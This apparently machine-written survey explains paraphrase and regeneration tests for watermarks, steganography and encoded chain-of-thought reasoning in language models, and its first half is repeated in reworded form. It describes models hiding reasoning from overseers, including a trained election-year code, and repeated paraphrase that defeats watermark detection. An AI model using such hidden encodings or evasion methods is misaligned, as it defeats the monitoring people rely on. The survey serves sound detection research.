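# Paraphrase and regeneration as tests of what a safety signal encodes

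## What do paraphrase and regeneration each keep, and what can the comparison show?

Paraphrase and regeneration tests help show which part of a generative AI model's output carries a signal. The tester transforms the output and checks whether the signal is still there. Paraphrase puts the same content into other words. Regeneration discards most of the output and has a model produce a new one from what remains, such as the question that prompted it. If a signal survives thorough rewording, the wording alone did not carry it. If it reappears in a new answer from a model that never saw the old one, it must have come from something other than the old text. Researchers run these tests on watermarks, hidden messages and the written reasoning of language models, and they run a similar test on images by adding noise and then removing it.

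Safety signals are properties of an output that matter for safety, whether or not anyone wants them there. A *watermark* is a wanted signal, a pattern that lets a detector recognise later where a text or image came from. In text, it usually sits in the choice of words. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then drawing one. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) adapts watermarks for its experiments in which a seed splits the vocabulary into groups and the sampler makes some tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector that knows the split can count the favoured tokens. With an even split, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured tokens, give or take seven, so a count of 130 is hard to explain by chance.

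A *backdoor* is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the *trigger*. For example, a model might write sound code unless the request contains one odd word. The signal of interest here is in the input, so the tester rewrites the input and checks whether the behaviour stops.

*Steganography* is the hiding of a message inside something that looks ordinary. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, formally define its goal as preventing an observer of the channel from detecting the message while keeping the mutual information between the message and the receiver's guess (the number of bits one reveals about the other) above zero. Steganography is also a concern with single models, because many now write out a *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and overseers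 read that text for signs of trouble. *Encoded reasoning* would occur if a model stored steps of its reasoning there in a way other readers could not follow. Roger and Greenblatt built a small example. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to open its answers with one of 18 bland introductory sentences, each standing for a different election year. The model needed the year to work out a user's politics and agree with them. It then matched the user's views about 80% of the time, against 54% for a model that answered directly. Randomly chosen introductions brought no gain, which showed that the improvement came from the code.

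Motwani and colleagues cite a common definition of deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others, to some end other than the truth. Examining a single answer cannot establish that a claim is deceptive in this sense, because one answer cannot show that the behavior is systematic.

Each of these signals needs a carrier, which could be the output's form, its meaning, or the model that produced it together with its sampling method. Form covers layout, spelling, word choice and sentence structure, while meaning includes the choice of what to mention at all. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) sorts hidden messages in text along these lines, with formatting and wording as separate classes of form. A signal carried by the model and its sampling method still appears in the form or meaning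 of particular texts, but it comes from a lasting tendency that will produce it again.

### Two definitions and the range between them

To produce a *faithful rewrite*, a rewriter R takes the whole original output y and samples a new output y′ from R(· | y), subject to the condition that y′ has the same meaning as y. In *regeneration*, a model G takes only partial information s about the original or its circumstances and samples y′ from G(· | s). This information may be a summary, a noised copy, or the prompt alone.

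What counts as "meaning" in the first definition depends on what the output is for, so a tester has to decide that before deciding what a rewrite must keep. Roger and Greenblatt used two paraphrasers, one told to keep the semantic content of an answer and another told to keep only what was relevant to the question. The second could drop an anecdote that the first had to preserve. They also mention that paraphrasing can do little about a large prime number in cryptographic code. The choice of prime might hold a hidden message, but a rewriter too weak to find another suitable prime has to copy it.

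Paraphrase and regeneration are two ends of a range defined by how much of the original is kept. For images, this depends on how much noise is added before a generative model rebuilds the picture. *SDEdit* (2021) notes that with enough noise, the model produces a random realistic image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, call the whole family "regeneration", although at low noise the result is close enough to the original to behave more like a faithful rewrite. For text, one can count shared word pairs. Of the two paraphrasers that Anwar and colleagues compared, the milder kept 46 to 74% of the original's pairs, while 68 to 84% of the pairs in the harsher one's output were new. Summaries are closer to the regeneration end because they also discard content, and at the very end only the prompt is kept.

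In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers could still tell which model wrote a text after different kinds of rewriting. They collected answers to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier to identify the model behind each answer. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then had another language model rewrite the answers and trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions. Accuracy was 91% after paraphrase, 92% after translation into Chinese, and 58% after summary in one paragraph.

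The translation result is the most striking because no English word survives it. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning carries part of the signature. That seems right, but paraphrase and translation also leave length and the order of points roughly unchanged, so structure may account for some of the 91%. They also ran the opposite test, shuffling the words of each answer to destroy its sentences but keep its vocabulary, and accuracy was still 89%. Word choice and content evidently both carry the signature, and either is nearly enough by itself. So if a signal survives a paraphrase, it did not depend on the original wording, though that wording may still have carried part of it.

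In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of several models had written an image caption. It was right 99.7% of the time, and more than 95% of the time after the captions were paraphrased. They then gave the captions of three of the models to an image generator and tried to identify which model had written each caption from the new picture alone. Accuracy fell to about 50%, where chance was 33%. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to the image generators, which failed to carry over the differences in detail, colour and layout that the captions contained. The loss of writing style, which a picture can't show, is ruled out as the main explanation because the signature survived paraphrase, and a classifier still identified the model 93% of the time when the captions were reduced to keywords. Regeneration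 can therefore lose a signal that lies in the meaning if the generator follows its input poorly.

Comparing versions that keep different amounts of the original can also show how much the discarded part contributed. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo produce new versions of the stronger GPT-4's solutions to mathematics questions. In one condition, it paraphrased the whole solution. In another, it saw only GPT-4's final answer and wrote the reasoning from scratch. In a third, it wrote its own solution, and the experimenters replaced its final answer with GPT-4's. An automated judge rated the results. The paraphrases that took account of the question kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage, and the regenerated versions did worse. So some of what made GPT-4's solutions good was in the reasoning, not only the final answer, and paraphrasing preserved it.

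### One answer, four signals

An invented case shows how the two operations divide the work. Someone asks model A how to keep houseplants alive through the winter, and A replies:

> Water less often than in summer. Aim for bright light near a window. Indoor plants take in no water at all below 18 degrees. Try Verdano feed once a month.

Suppose that A's sampler adds a word-choice watermark to everything A writes. Four short sentences are too few for a detector, so its score is pooled over many such answers. The first letters of the sentences spell WAIT because A had a hidden instruction, in this run only, to include that message. The third sentence is false, an error A rarely makes. Training has also given A a preference for Verdano, a made-up brand. Model B has no watermark, no hidden instruction and no trained preference for Verdano.

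The tester now produces three texts: B's paraphrase of the answer, a fresh answer by A to the same question, and a fresh answer by B.

| Signal | Paraphrase by B | Fresh answer by A | Fresh answer by B | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-choice watermark | Mostly gone | Present | Absent | The wording holds the mark, and A's sampler puts it there |
| Acrostic (WAIT) | Gone | Absent | Absent | The message lay in the form of that one answer |
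| False claim about water | Present | Rare | Rare | The claim lay in the meaning of that one answer; A has no settled tendency to make it |
| Preference for Verdano | Present | Present at A's usual rate | Rare | A's training supplies it, and it reaches the reader through the meaning |

Both operations are needed to give each signal its own pattern of results. The passing error and the trained bias both survive paraphrase intact, and the watermark and the acrostic both vanish, so paraphrase alone does not distinguish the signals within either pair. Using only a fresh answer from A would not distinguish the watermark from the bias.

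The column for B has little in it, but it helps show whether a behavior is specific to A. If B also recommended Verdano, A's training would no longer be the obvious explanation, because the question might have mentioned the brand or both models might have learned the preference from the same web pages. Likewise, if B made the same false claim as A, both might be repeating a popular misconception.

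Other departures from the table need other explanations. If an acrostic returned whenever A answered afresh, its source would be A or the prompt. If an acrostic survived B's paraphrase, B might only have kept the first word of each sentence, or it might have noticed the message and copied it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore want a paraphraser too weak to read and keep hidden information. The paraphraser also should not be A itself, because A's sampler would add a new watermark to the paraphrase.

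Regeneration also has to be repeated. A paraphrase tests one text, but a fresh answer is only one sample from many possible answers, so the comparison should use how often the false claim appears. If A makes the claim in one answer out of five, there is about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) that ten fresh answers will all lack it, and someone who stopped at ten could easily mistake a persistent tendency for a one-time slip.

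### Why rewriting cannot add to a hidden message

Let M be the hidden message, Y the original output and Y′ the rewritten one. If the rewriter sees only Y and has no other connection to M, then

I(M; Y′) ≤ I(M; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. This is the data-processing inequality, and the proof takes two lines. Y and Y′ together reveal exactly as much about M as Y alone, because once Y is known the rewriter's output has nothing to add. And Y′ alone cannot reveal more than Y and Y′ together. However clever the paraphraser, then, it can only preserve the message or lose some of it.

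Regeneration is informative because of the condition on the rewriter. When A answers the question afresh, it does not see Y, but it does have the prompt and its own trained weights. If the signal comes back, the inequality implies that the prompt or the weights must be connected to it, unless the match is a coincidence.

A perfect paraphrase keeps the meaning of Y, so it cannot remove whatever part of M was encoded in the choice of meaning. Motwani and colleagues call paraphrasing an insufficient defence against steganography partly because it leaves semantic entropy, the writer's freedom to choose what to state. For example, a writer who may pick any four of sixteen equally good houseplant tips has 1,820 possible selections, enough to encode nearly eleven bits, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that selection.

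The inequality concerns the information an unlimited reader could extract, but actual detectors are limited. Anwar and colleagues measure *usable* information, defined by how much a text improves the decisions of a given class of readers, and they note that this quantity need not obey the inequality. For example, Rot13 is a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Decoding a Rot13 message adds no information for an unlimited reader, but it adds a great deal of usable information for a reader who could not decode it. A detector may well do better on a rewritten text than on the original for the same reason, without contradicting the inequality. The converse matters more in practice. If a detector fails after a rewrite, this shows only that the detector can no longer use the information, not that the rewrite removed it.

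### Controls

A signal can also disappear because the paraphrase damaged the content. If B had left out the last sentence of the houseplant answer because it read like an advertisement, the preference for Verdano would have disappeared, and we would have mistaken it for a quirk of wording. Anwar and colleagues raise this objection to using paraphrase as a test for encoded reasoning. If performance holds up on paraphrased text, either there was no code or the code survived. If performance drops, either the code mattered and was removed, or the paraphraser damaged the reasoning. I don't see how to tell these explanations apart by argument alone, so the test needs controls.

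## What do paraphrase and regeneration each keep, and what can the comparison show?

Paraphrase and regeneration tests transform the output of a generative AI model and check whether a signal is still there, in order to find out what carries it. A paraphrase puts the same content into other words. Regeneration discards most of the output and has a model produce a new one from what is left, such as the question that prompted it. If a signal survives a thorough change of wording, the wording alone did not carry it. If it reappears in a new answer generated without access to the old one, something other than the old text must have supplied it. Researchers run such tests on watermarks, hidden messages and the written reasoning of language models, and they run similar tests on images by adding noise and then removing it.

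Safety signals are properties of an output that matter for safety, whether or not anyone wants them there. A *watermark* is a wanted signal, a pattern that lets a detector later recognise where a text or image came from. In text, the pattern is usually in the choice of words. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then drawing one. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) adapted watermarks for their experiments in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. In these watermarks, a seed splits the vocabulary into groups, and the sampler makes some tokens slightly more likely than they would otherwise be. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector that knows the split can count the favoured tokens. With an even split, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured tokens, give or take seven, so a count of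 130 is hard to explain by chance.

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain feature, the *trigger*. For example, a model might write sound code unless the request contains one odd word. Here the signal being tested is in the input, so the tester rewrites the input and checks whether the behaviour stops.

*Steganography* is the hiding of a message inside something that looks ordinary. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) state its goal formally in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. An observer of the channel should not be able to detect the message, while the mutual information (the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another) between the message and the receiver's guess at it stays above zero. Steganography is also a concern with single models because many of them write out a *chain of thought*, the text in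 which a model reasons before it answers, and overseers read that text for signs of trouble. A model that stored steps of its reasoning there in a way other readers could not follow would be using *encoded reasoning*. In a small example, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to open its answers with one of 18 bland introductory sentences, each standing for a different election year. The model needed the year to work out a user's politics and agree with them. It then matched the user's views about 80% of the time, against 54% for a model that answered directly. Introductions picked at random brought no gain, so the improvement came from the code.

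A common definition, cited by Motwani and colleagues, describes deception as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. Under this definition, examining a single answer cannot establish that a claim is deceptive, because one answer cannot show that the behavior is systematic.

These signals can be carried by the form of the output, by its meaning, or by the model that produced it, together with its sampling method. Form includes layout, spelling, word choice and sentence structure, while meaning includes the choice of what to mention. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, similarly classify messages hidden in text by form and meaning, with formatting and wording as separate classes of form. A signal carried by the model and its sampling method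 still appears in particular texts through their form or meaning, but it comes from a lasting tendency that will produce it again.

### Two definitions and the range between them

In a *faithful rewrite*, a rewriter R is given the whole original y and draws a new output y′ from R(· | y), which must have the same meaning as y. In *regeneration*, a model G is given only partial information s about the original or its circumstances, and draws y′ from G(· | s). This information may be a summary, a noised copy, or the prompt alone.

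A tester has to decide what an output is for before deciding what meaning a rewrite must keep. Roger and Greenblatt told one paraphraser to keep the semantic content of an answer and another to keep only what was relevant to the question, so the first had to keep an irrelevant anecdote that the second could drop. They also mention that the choice of a large prime number in cryptographic code might hide a message. A paraphraser too weak to find another suitable prime can't remove that message, because it has to copy the original number.

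Paraphrase and regeneration are two ends of a range, ordered by how much of the original is kept. For images, this depends on how much noise is added before a generative model rebuilds the picture. With enough noise, the model produces a random realistic image, as *SDEdit* (2021) points out. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls all of these methods "regeneration", although at low noise the result is so close to the original that it behaves more like a paraphrase. For text, shared word pairs are one measure of how much is kept. Of two paraphrasers that Anwar and colleagues compared, the milder kept 46 to 74% of the original's word pairs, while 68 to 84% of the pairs in the harsher one's output were new. Summaries are further along the range because they also discard content, and regenerating from the prompt alone is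 at the far end.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how one signal, the author's identity, fades along this range. They collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek to the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. The classifier was right about 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then had another language model rewrite the answers and trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions. Accuracy was 91% after paraphrase, 92% after translation into Chinese, and 58% after reduction to a one-paragraph summary.

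The translation result is striking because hardly any of the original wording can survive translation. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning carries part of the signature. That seems right, though paraphrase and translation also roughly preserve length and the order of points, so some of the 91% accuracy may come from structure. They also tested the reverse by shuffling the words of each answer, which destroys the sentences but keeps the vocabulary, and accuracy was still 89%. The signature is evidently present in both word choice and content, and a classifier can use either. So when a signal survives a paraphrase, the original wording was not necessary to it, but may still have carried some of it.

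*Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of several models had written an image caption. It was right 99.7% of the time, and accuracy stayed above 95% after the captions were paraphrased. The researchers then gave captions from three of the models to an image generator and tried to identify the caption's author from the new image alone. Accuracy fell to about 50%, where chance was 33%. A classifier could still identify the author 93% of the time when the captions were reduced to keywords. This result and the paraphrase result suggest that the signature lay in the captions' content rather than their style, which an image cannot show. Tao and colleagues attribute the loss to the image generators, which failed to reproduce the captions' differences in detail, colour and layout. Regeneration can therefore lose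 a signal that lies in the meaning because the generator follows its instructions poorly.

Comparing points on the range can also show how much the discarded part contributed. Roger and Greenblatt took GPT-4's solutions to mathematics questions and had the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produce new versions under several conditions. In one, it paraphrased the whole solution. In another, it was given the question and GPT-4's final answer as a hint, and wrote the reasoning from scratch. In a third, it wrote its own solution, and the experimenters replaced its final answer with GPT-4's. An automated judge rated the results. The paraphrases that took account of the question kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage, and the regenerated versions did worse. So some of what made GPT-4's solutions better was in the text of the reasoning, not just the final answer, and paraphrasing preserved it.

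### One answer, four signals

An invented case shows how the two operations divide the work. Someone asks model A how to keep houseplants alive through the winter, and A replies:

> Water less often than in summer. Aim for bright light near a window. Indoor plants take in no water at all below 18 degrees. Try Verdano feed once a month.

Suppose that model A's sampler adds a word-choice watermark to everything A writes. Four short sentences are too few for a detector, so imagine the score pooled over many such answers. The first letters of the sentences spell WAIT, a message that a hidden instruction in this one run called for. The third sentence is false, an error A rarely makes. A's training has also left it with a preference for Verdano, a made-up brand. Model B has no watermark, no hidden instruction and no training related to Verdano.

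The tester now collects three texts: B's paraphrase of the answer, a fresh answer by A to the same question, and a fresh answer by B to that question.

| Signal | Paraphrase by B | Fresh answer by A | Fresh answer by B | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-choice watermark | Mostly gone | Present | Absent | The wording holds the mark, and A's sampler puts it there |
| Acrostic (WAIT) | Gone | Absent | Absent | The message lay in the form of that one answer |
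| False claim about water | Present | Rare | Rare | The claim lay in the meaning of that one answer; A has no settled tendency to make it |
| Preference for Verdano | Present | Present at A's usual rate | Rare | A's training supplies it, and it reaches the reader through the meaning |

Both operations are needed to give each signal its own pattern of results. Paraphrase alone does not distinguish the passing error from the trained bias, since both survive it, or the watermark from the acrostic, since both disappear. A fresh answer by A does not, on its own, distinguish the watermark from the bias.

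The column for B, though mostly empty, helps show whether a behavior is specific to A. If B also recommended Verdano, A's training would no longer be the obvious explanation, because the question might have mentioned the brand or both models might have learned the preference from the same web pages. Similarly, if B also made the false claim, both models might be repeating a popular misconception.

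An acrostic's behavior might also differ from the table. If the acrostic returned whenever A answered afresh, it would come from A or the prompt. If it survived B's paraphrase, B might only have kept the first word of each sentence, or B might have noticed the message and copied it. The second possibility is why Roger and Greenblatt want a paraphraser too weak to read and keep hidden information. A should not do the paraphrasing either, because its sampler would add a new watermark to the result.

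Regeneration also needs repeating. A paraphrase tests one text, but a fresh answer is one draw from many possible answers, so the comparison should use how often the claim appears. If A makes the false claim in one answer out of five, there is about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) that ten fresh answers will all lack it. Someone who stopped at ten could then mistake a recurring error for a one-off.

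### Why rewriting cannot add to a hidden message

Let M be the hidden message, Y the original output and Y′ the rewritten one. If the rewriter sees only Y and has no other connection to M, then

I(M; Y′) ≤ I(M; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. This is the data-processing inequality, and the proof is short. Y and Y′ together reveal exactly as much about M as Y alone, because to someone who already has Y the rewriter's output adds nothing. And Y′ alone cannot reveal more than Y and Y′ together. However clever the paraphraser, then, it can only preserve the message or lose some of it.

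Regeneration is useful because of the condition on the rewriter. When A answers the question again, it has the prompt, its trained weights and its sampler, but it does not see Y. If the signal keeps reappearing, at least one of those three must be connected to the signal.

The same reasoning limits what paraphrase can remove. A perfect paraphrase preserves the meaning of Y, so it also preserves any part of M carried by the choice of meaning. Motwani and colleagues call paraphrasing an insufficient defence against steganography partly because it leaves what they term semantic entropy, roughly the freedom a writer has in deciding what to state. The amount of information preserved this way need not be small. A writer who may pick any four of sixteen equally good houseplant tips has 1,820 possible selections, enough to encode nearly eleven bits, and a faithful paraphrase preserves the selection.

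The inequality concerns the information an unlimited reader could extract from a text, but actual detectors are limited. Anwar and colleagues work with a measure of *usable* information, defined by how much a text improves the decisions of a given class of readers, and this measure need not obey the inequality. For example, decoding a message in Rot13, a toy cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, adds no information in the first sense, but it greatly helps a reader who could not decipher the original. A detector may therefore well do better on a rewritten text than on the original. More importantly in practice, a detector's failure after a rewrite shows only that this detector can no longer use whatever information remains.

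### Controls

A signal can also disappear because the rewrite damaged the content. If B had left out the last sentence of the houseplant answer because it read like an advertisement, the paraphrase would have lost the preference for Verdano, and the preference would have been mistaken for an effect of wording. Anwar and colleagues raise this objection to paraphrase as a test for encoded reasoning. If performance holds up on paraphrased text, either there was no code or the code survived. A drop in performance means either that the paraphraser removed a code that mattered or that it damaged the reasoning. Telling these explanations apart requires controls.

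The most basic check is to run the decoder on the original text before rewriting it. If a detector misses the signal in the original, its failure on the rewrite doesn't show whether rewriting removed the signal. Roger and Greenblatt built their evaluation around a known message for this reason. A program hides a random string of bits in an answer, a separate model paraphrases the answer, a decoder tries to recover the string, and a judge scores the quality of both versions. Because the experimenters know the string, they can measure how much of it was present before the paraphrase and how much remained afterward.

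Next, the tester should put unmarked outputs through the same rewrite, because paraphrasing adds patterns of its own and a detector may react to those. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after a language model rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often labeled the writers as older and as having stronger moral concerns. The rewriting caused these shifts, and the one for age was about one standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that processing changes both marked and unmarked images. Without rewritten, unmarked examples, the tester can't tell whether a score moved because the signal faded or because the rewrite shifts all scores.

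The remaining control is to check that the paraphrase kept the meaning, and the usual methods are rather crude. For mathematics questions, one can compare the numbers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes an automatic version, which rejects any paraphrase whose numbers differ from the original's and tries again until they match. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 paraphrased questions in which 13 had altered numbers. The audit also found a subtler fault. One question mentioned five pen pals and no longer writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3", which did part of the sum for the reader. Comparing numbers would miss other errors. One paraphrase that Anwar and colleagues examined changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742, which made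 the applicant's expenses twelve times too high without changing a digit.

Combining paraphrase with other tests gives firmer evidence than showing that an effect survives a single rewrite. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that eleven language models, choosing which of thirty papers to cite, kept favouring the same few. To test whether the papers' content was responsible, they paraphrased the papers under controlled conditions, moved content between slots and redrew the design. From the three together, they attributed about 90% of the variation in one model's preferences to content.

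### Reading the scores

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, missing marked outputs and flagging unmarked ones, and any detector can avoid the first by flagging everything. Researchers therefore report a *detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate*, which is the share of marked outputs a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag a stated share of unmarked ones, often 1%. Zhao and colleagues explain how to set the threshold for a 32-bit image watermark. In an unmarked image, each bit the detector reads should match the secret by chance half the time, like a coin toss. The chance of 23 or more matches out of 32 is almost exactly 1%, and the chance of 22 or more is 2.5%, so the threshold is 23. This calculation assumes that the bits read from unmarked images do behave like coin tosses. That may no longer hold after a rewrite, which is another reason to rewrite unmarked outputs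 and count the false positives.

Many experiments on hidden messages instead ask a decoder for one of two answers and report how often it is right. If the two answers are equally common, a decoder that is guessing scores about 50%. A score well below 50% means the decoder's answers are still related to the correct ones, so it doesn't prove that the message was removed. In one test by Anwar and colleagues, a decoder that had been perfect on the original summaries was right only 38% of the time after the harsher paraphrase. Guessing on a thousand summaries would almost never produce a score that low. Reversing the decoder's answers would have made them right 62% of the time, so something in the rewritten summaries still tracked the correct answer, either a residue of the code or the ordinary content of the summary. This can happen when a code rests on choosing between two synonyms. If the paraphraser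 replaces every word with its synonym, each 0 becomes a 1 and each 1 becomes a 0, so the decoder scores zero even though reversing its answers would recover the whole message.

A score of exactly 50% is also ambiguous, because a new style can make a decoder give the same answer every time, which also produces a score of 50%. Sun and colleagues addressed both problems by training new classifiers on the rewritten texts. A new classifier learns whatever connection remains, reversed or not, so its failure is better evidence that little usable signal is left.

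## Do text watermarks survive paraphrase?

A paraphrase usually weakens a text watermark without erasing it. Whether a detector still finds the mark depends on where the mark lies and how much text the detector can examine. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the green-list watermark, the most studied scheme. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and later papers call it KGW, after that paper's first three authors.

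### The green-list watermark step by step

For every token it writes, the sampler goes through five steps:

1. The language model reads the text so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the logit.
2. A hash function turns the previous token into the seed of a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
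4. The sampler adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and converts the logits into probabilities.
5. It draws the next token from those probabilities.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by e^δ. With δ = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so a 50% chance of drawing a green token becomes 88%. δ has little effect when only one continuation makes sense. For example, "Obama" remains the likely word after "Barack" even when it is red. Passages that leave little choice of words, such as code or a quotation, therefore carry only a weak watermark.

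The detector does not need the model. Anyone who has the hash function and the generator can rebuild the green list at each position, count the green tokens G among all T tokens, and compute

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens in excess of chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text, so z is the excess in standard deviations. If 150 of 200 tokens are green and γ = 0.5, the excess is 50, the standard deviation is 7.07, and z is 7.1. A threshold of 4 wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with δ = 2, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% scored above 4. The misses were mainly passages where the model had few plausible next tokens, typically memorized text.

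A paraphrase lowers the count of green tokens by replacing some of them and by changing the tokens that seed the lists for their successors. A surviving token is green at the watermarked rate only if its predecessor also survives right before it, so the count depends on the share of neighbouring pairs that survive. That share was under a third in the output of Anwar and colleagues' harsher paraphraser.

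Suppose 30% of the tokens in a paraphrase are still green 75% of the time, the marked rate, and the rest are green half of the time. The expected green share is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 57.5%. In 200 tokens, that is 115 green tokens, and z falls to 2.1, well short of the threshold. In 2,000 tokens, it is 1,150, and z is 6.7.

The paraphraser did the same damage in both cases. The longer text gives a clear result because the excess grows in proportion to T while the chance variation grows only with its square root. In a second paper, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give the general rule. If green tokens are a fraction ε more common than chance predicts, the expected score reaches z after

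T = z²(1 − γ)/(ε²γ)

tokens. In the example ε is 0.15, so an expected score of 4 takes about 710 tokens. Halving ε quadruples the length. A weakened signal can thus be recovered from longer text.

Under the same assumptions, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% (a threshold of about 2.3) should catch roughly 42% of such paraphrases at 200 tokens, 61% at 300, and practically all of them at 2,000.

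### Single and repeated paraphrase

The first large tests appeared in 2023 and used passages of about 300 tokens. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on paragraphs from different English translations of the same foreign novels, so it learned to reword whole paragraphs and reorder their content. They had the language model GPT2-XL continue Wikipedia passages, paraphrased each continuation once, and set every detector to a false-positive rate of 1%.

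| Detector | Original | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100.0% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 15.8% | 28.5% |

By an automatic measure of similarity, 94% of even the heavy paraphrases were closer to their originals than two human translations of the same passage typically are to each other. The watermark's 57% detection rate is near the 61% that the example above predicts for 300 tokens, though the settings differ and the match is partly luck. Detection was higher, at 69%, with the same amount of rewording but no reordering, which also fits the mechanism because reordering breaks up neighbouring pairs.

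The other four detectors look for traces that nobody deliberately added to the text. DetectGPT relies on a model's own text being more probable, according to that model, than slightly altered versions of it. Paraphrasing by another model mostly removes that property. RankGen, a model trained to recognise good continuations of a prompt, flagged more texts after the paraphrase than before. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrases being poorer continuations. If so, RankGen was detecting changes made by the paraphraser rather than remaining traces of GPT2-XL.

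Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues fed each paraphrase back into the paraphraser in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They tested 1,000 watermarked passages from the model OPT-13B, again using about 300 tokens per passage and a false-positive rate of 1%. One round with DIPPER cut the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7%, and one round with a general chat model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, cut it to 54.6%. Five rounds brought it below 20%. Detection falls further when the rewriter can check each version against the detector and keep the one that scores lowest.

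Repeated paraphrasing lowered quality modestly. Human raters gave 70% of the DIPPER versions one of the top two marks out of five for preserving content, and 61% of those from the fifth round. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 5.2 to 8.7. A model that answered questions about the passages was right 97% of the time before paraphrasing and 95.5% after. So the main facts survived five rounds, while finer content was lost more often. Some of the drop in detection may therefore come from rewrites that were not fully faithful to the original.

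Trained detectors of AI text seemed to withstand paraphrase better than watermarks did. After one sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, a classifier from OpenAI still caught about 92% of machine-written passages, down from 100%. But the paraphraser is also a language model, so the classifier may have been recognising its style rather than the first model's. Telling the two apart would require testing the classifier on human texts paraphrased in the same way.

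### How much text brings the mark back

Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected to judging a watermark at one fixed text length. In their second paper, they paraphrased watermarked passages with DIPPER and GPT-3.5 and measured detection at increasing lengths. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The AUC was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600.

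They also recruited 14 graduate students to rewrite passages by hand and remove the mark, with prizes for the best. The students removed it more effectively than both machine paraphrasers, but about 800 tokens on average were still enough to detect it in their versions, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The mark survives because people and machine paraphrasers reuse long words and set phrases from the original, and each reused run of tokens carries some of the mark.

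These results are compatible with those of Sadasivan and colleagues, who used shorter passages and more rounds of paraphrase. Each further round lowers ε, and the length of text needed for detection grows in proportion to 1/ε². Extra text is also not always available, since GPT-3.5 tended to summarise long inputs and cut passages of 600 tokens to about 300.

The standard test misses some of the remaining evidence because its single z-score depends only on the total count. Paraphrasers edit unevenly, so a passage may contain an almost intact stretch between stretches with no watermark, and averaging across them weakens the signal. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) instead compute z in a sliding window. They also paraphrase the suspect text further and record how much each window's score changes.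 A classifier trained on these features reached an AUC of 91.2% on 1,500-token texts after eight rounds of paraphrase.

The experiment put human passages through the same paraphrasers as the watermarked ones, a control that the learned detectors needed. Three of these detectors, which had scored between 91 and 96% on unparaphrased text, fell to between 41 and 44% and could no longer tell which texts had started out as machine-written. A detector with the key could still find the green-list mark in these texts, where general "AI style" was no longer a useful cue. Its AUC of 91% after eight rewrites does not guarantee a high detection rate at 1% false positives, but it does show that the rewrites left usable information behind.

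### Retrieval

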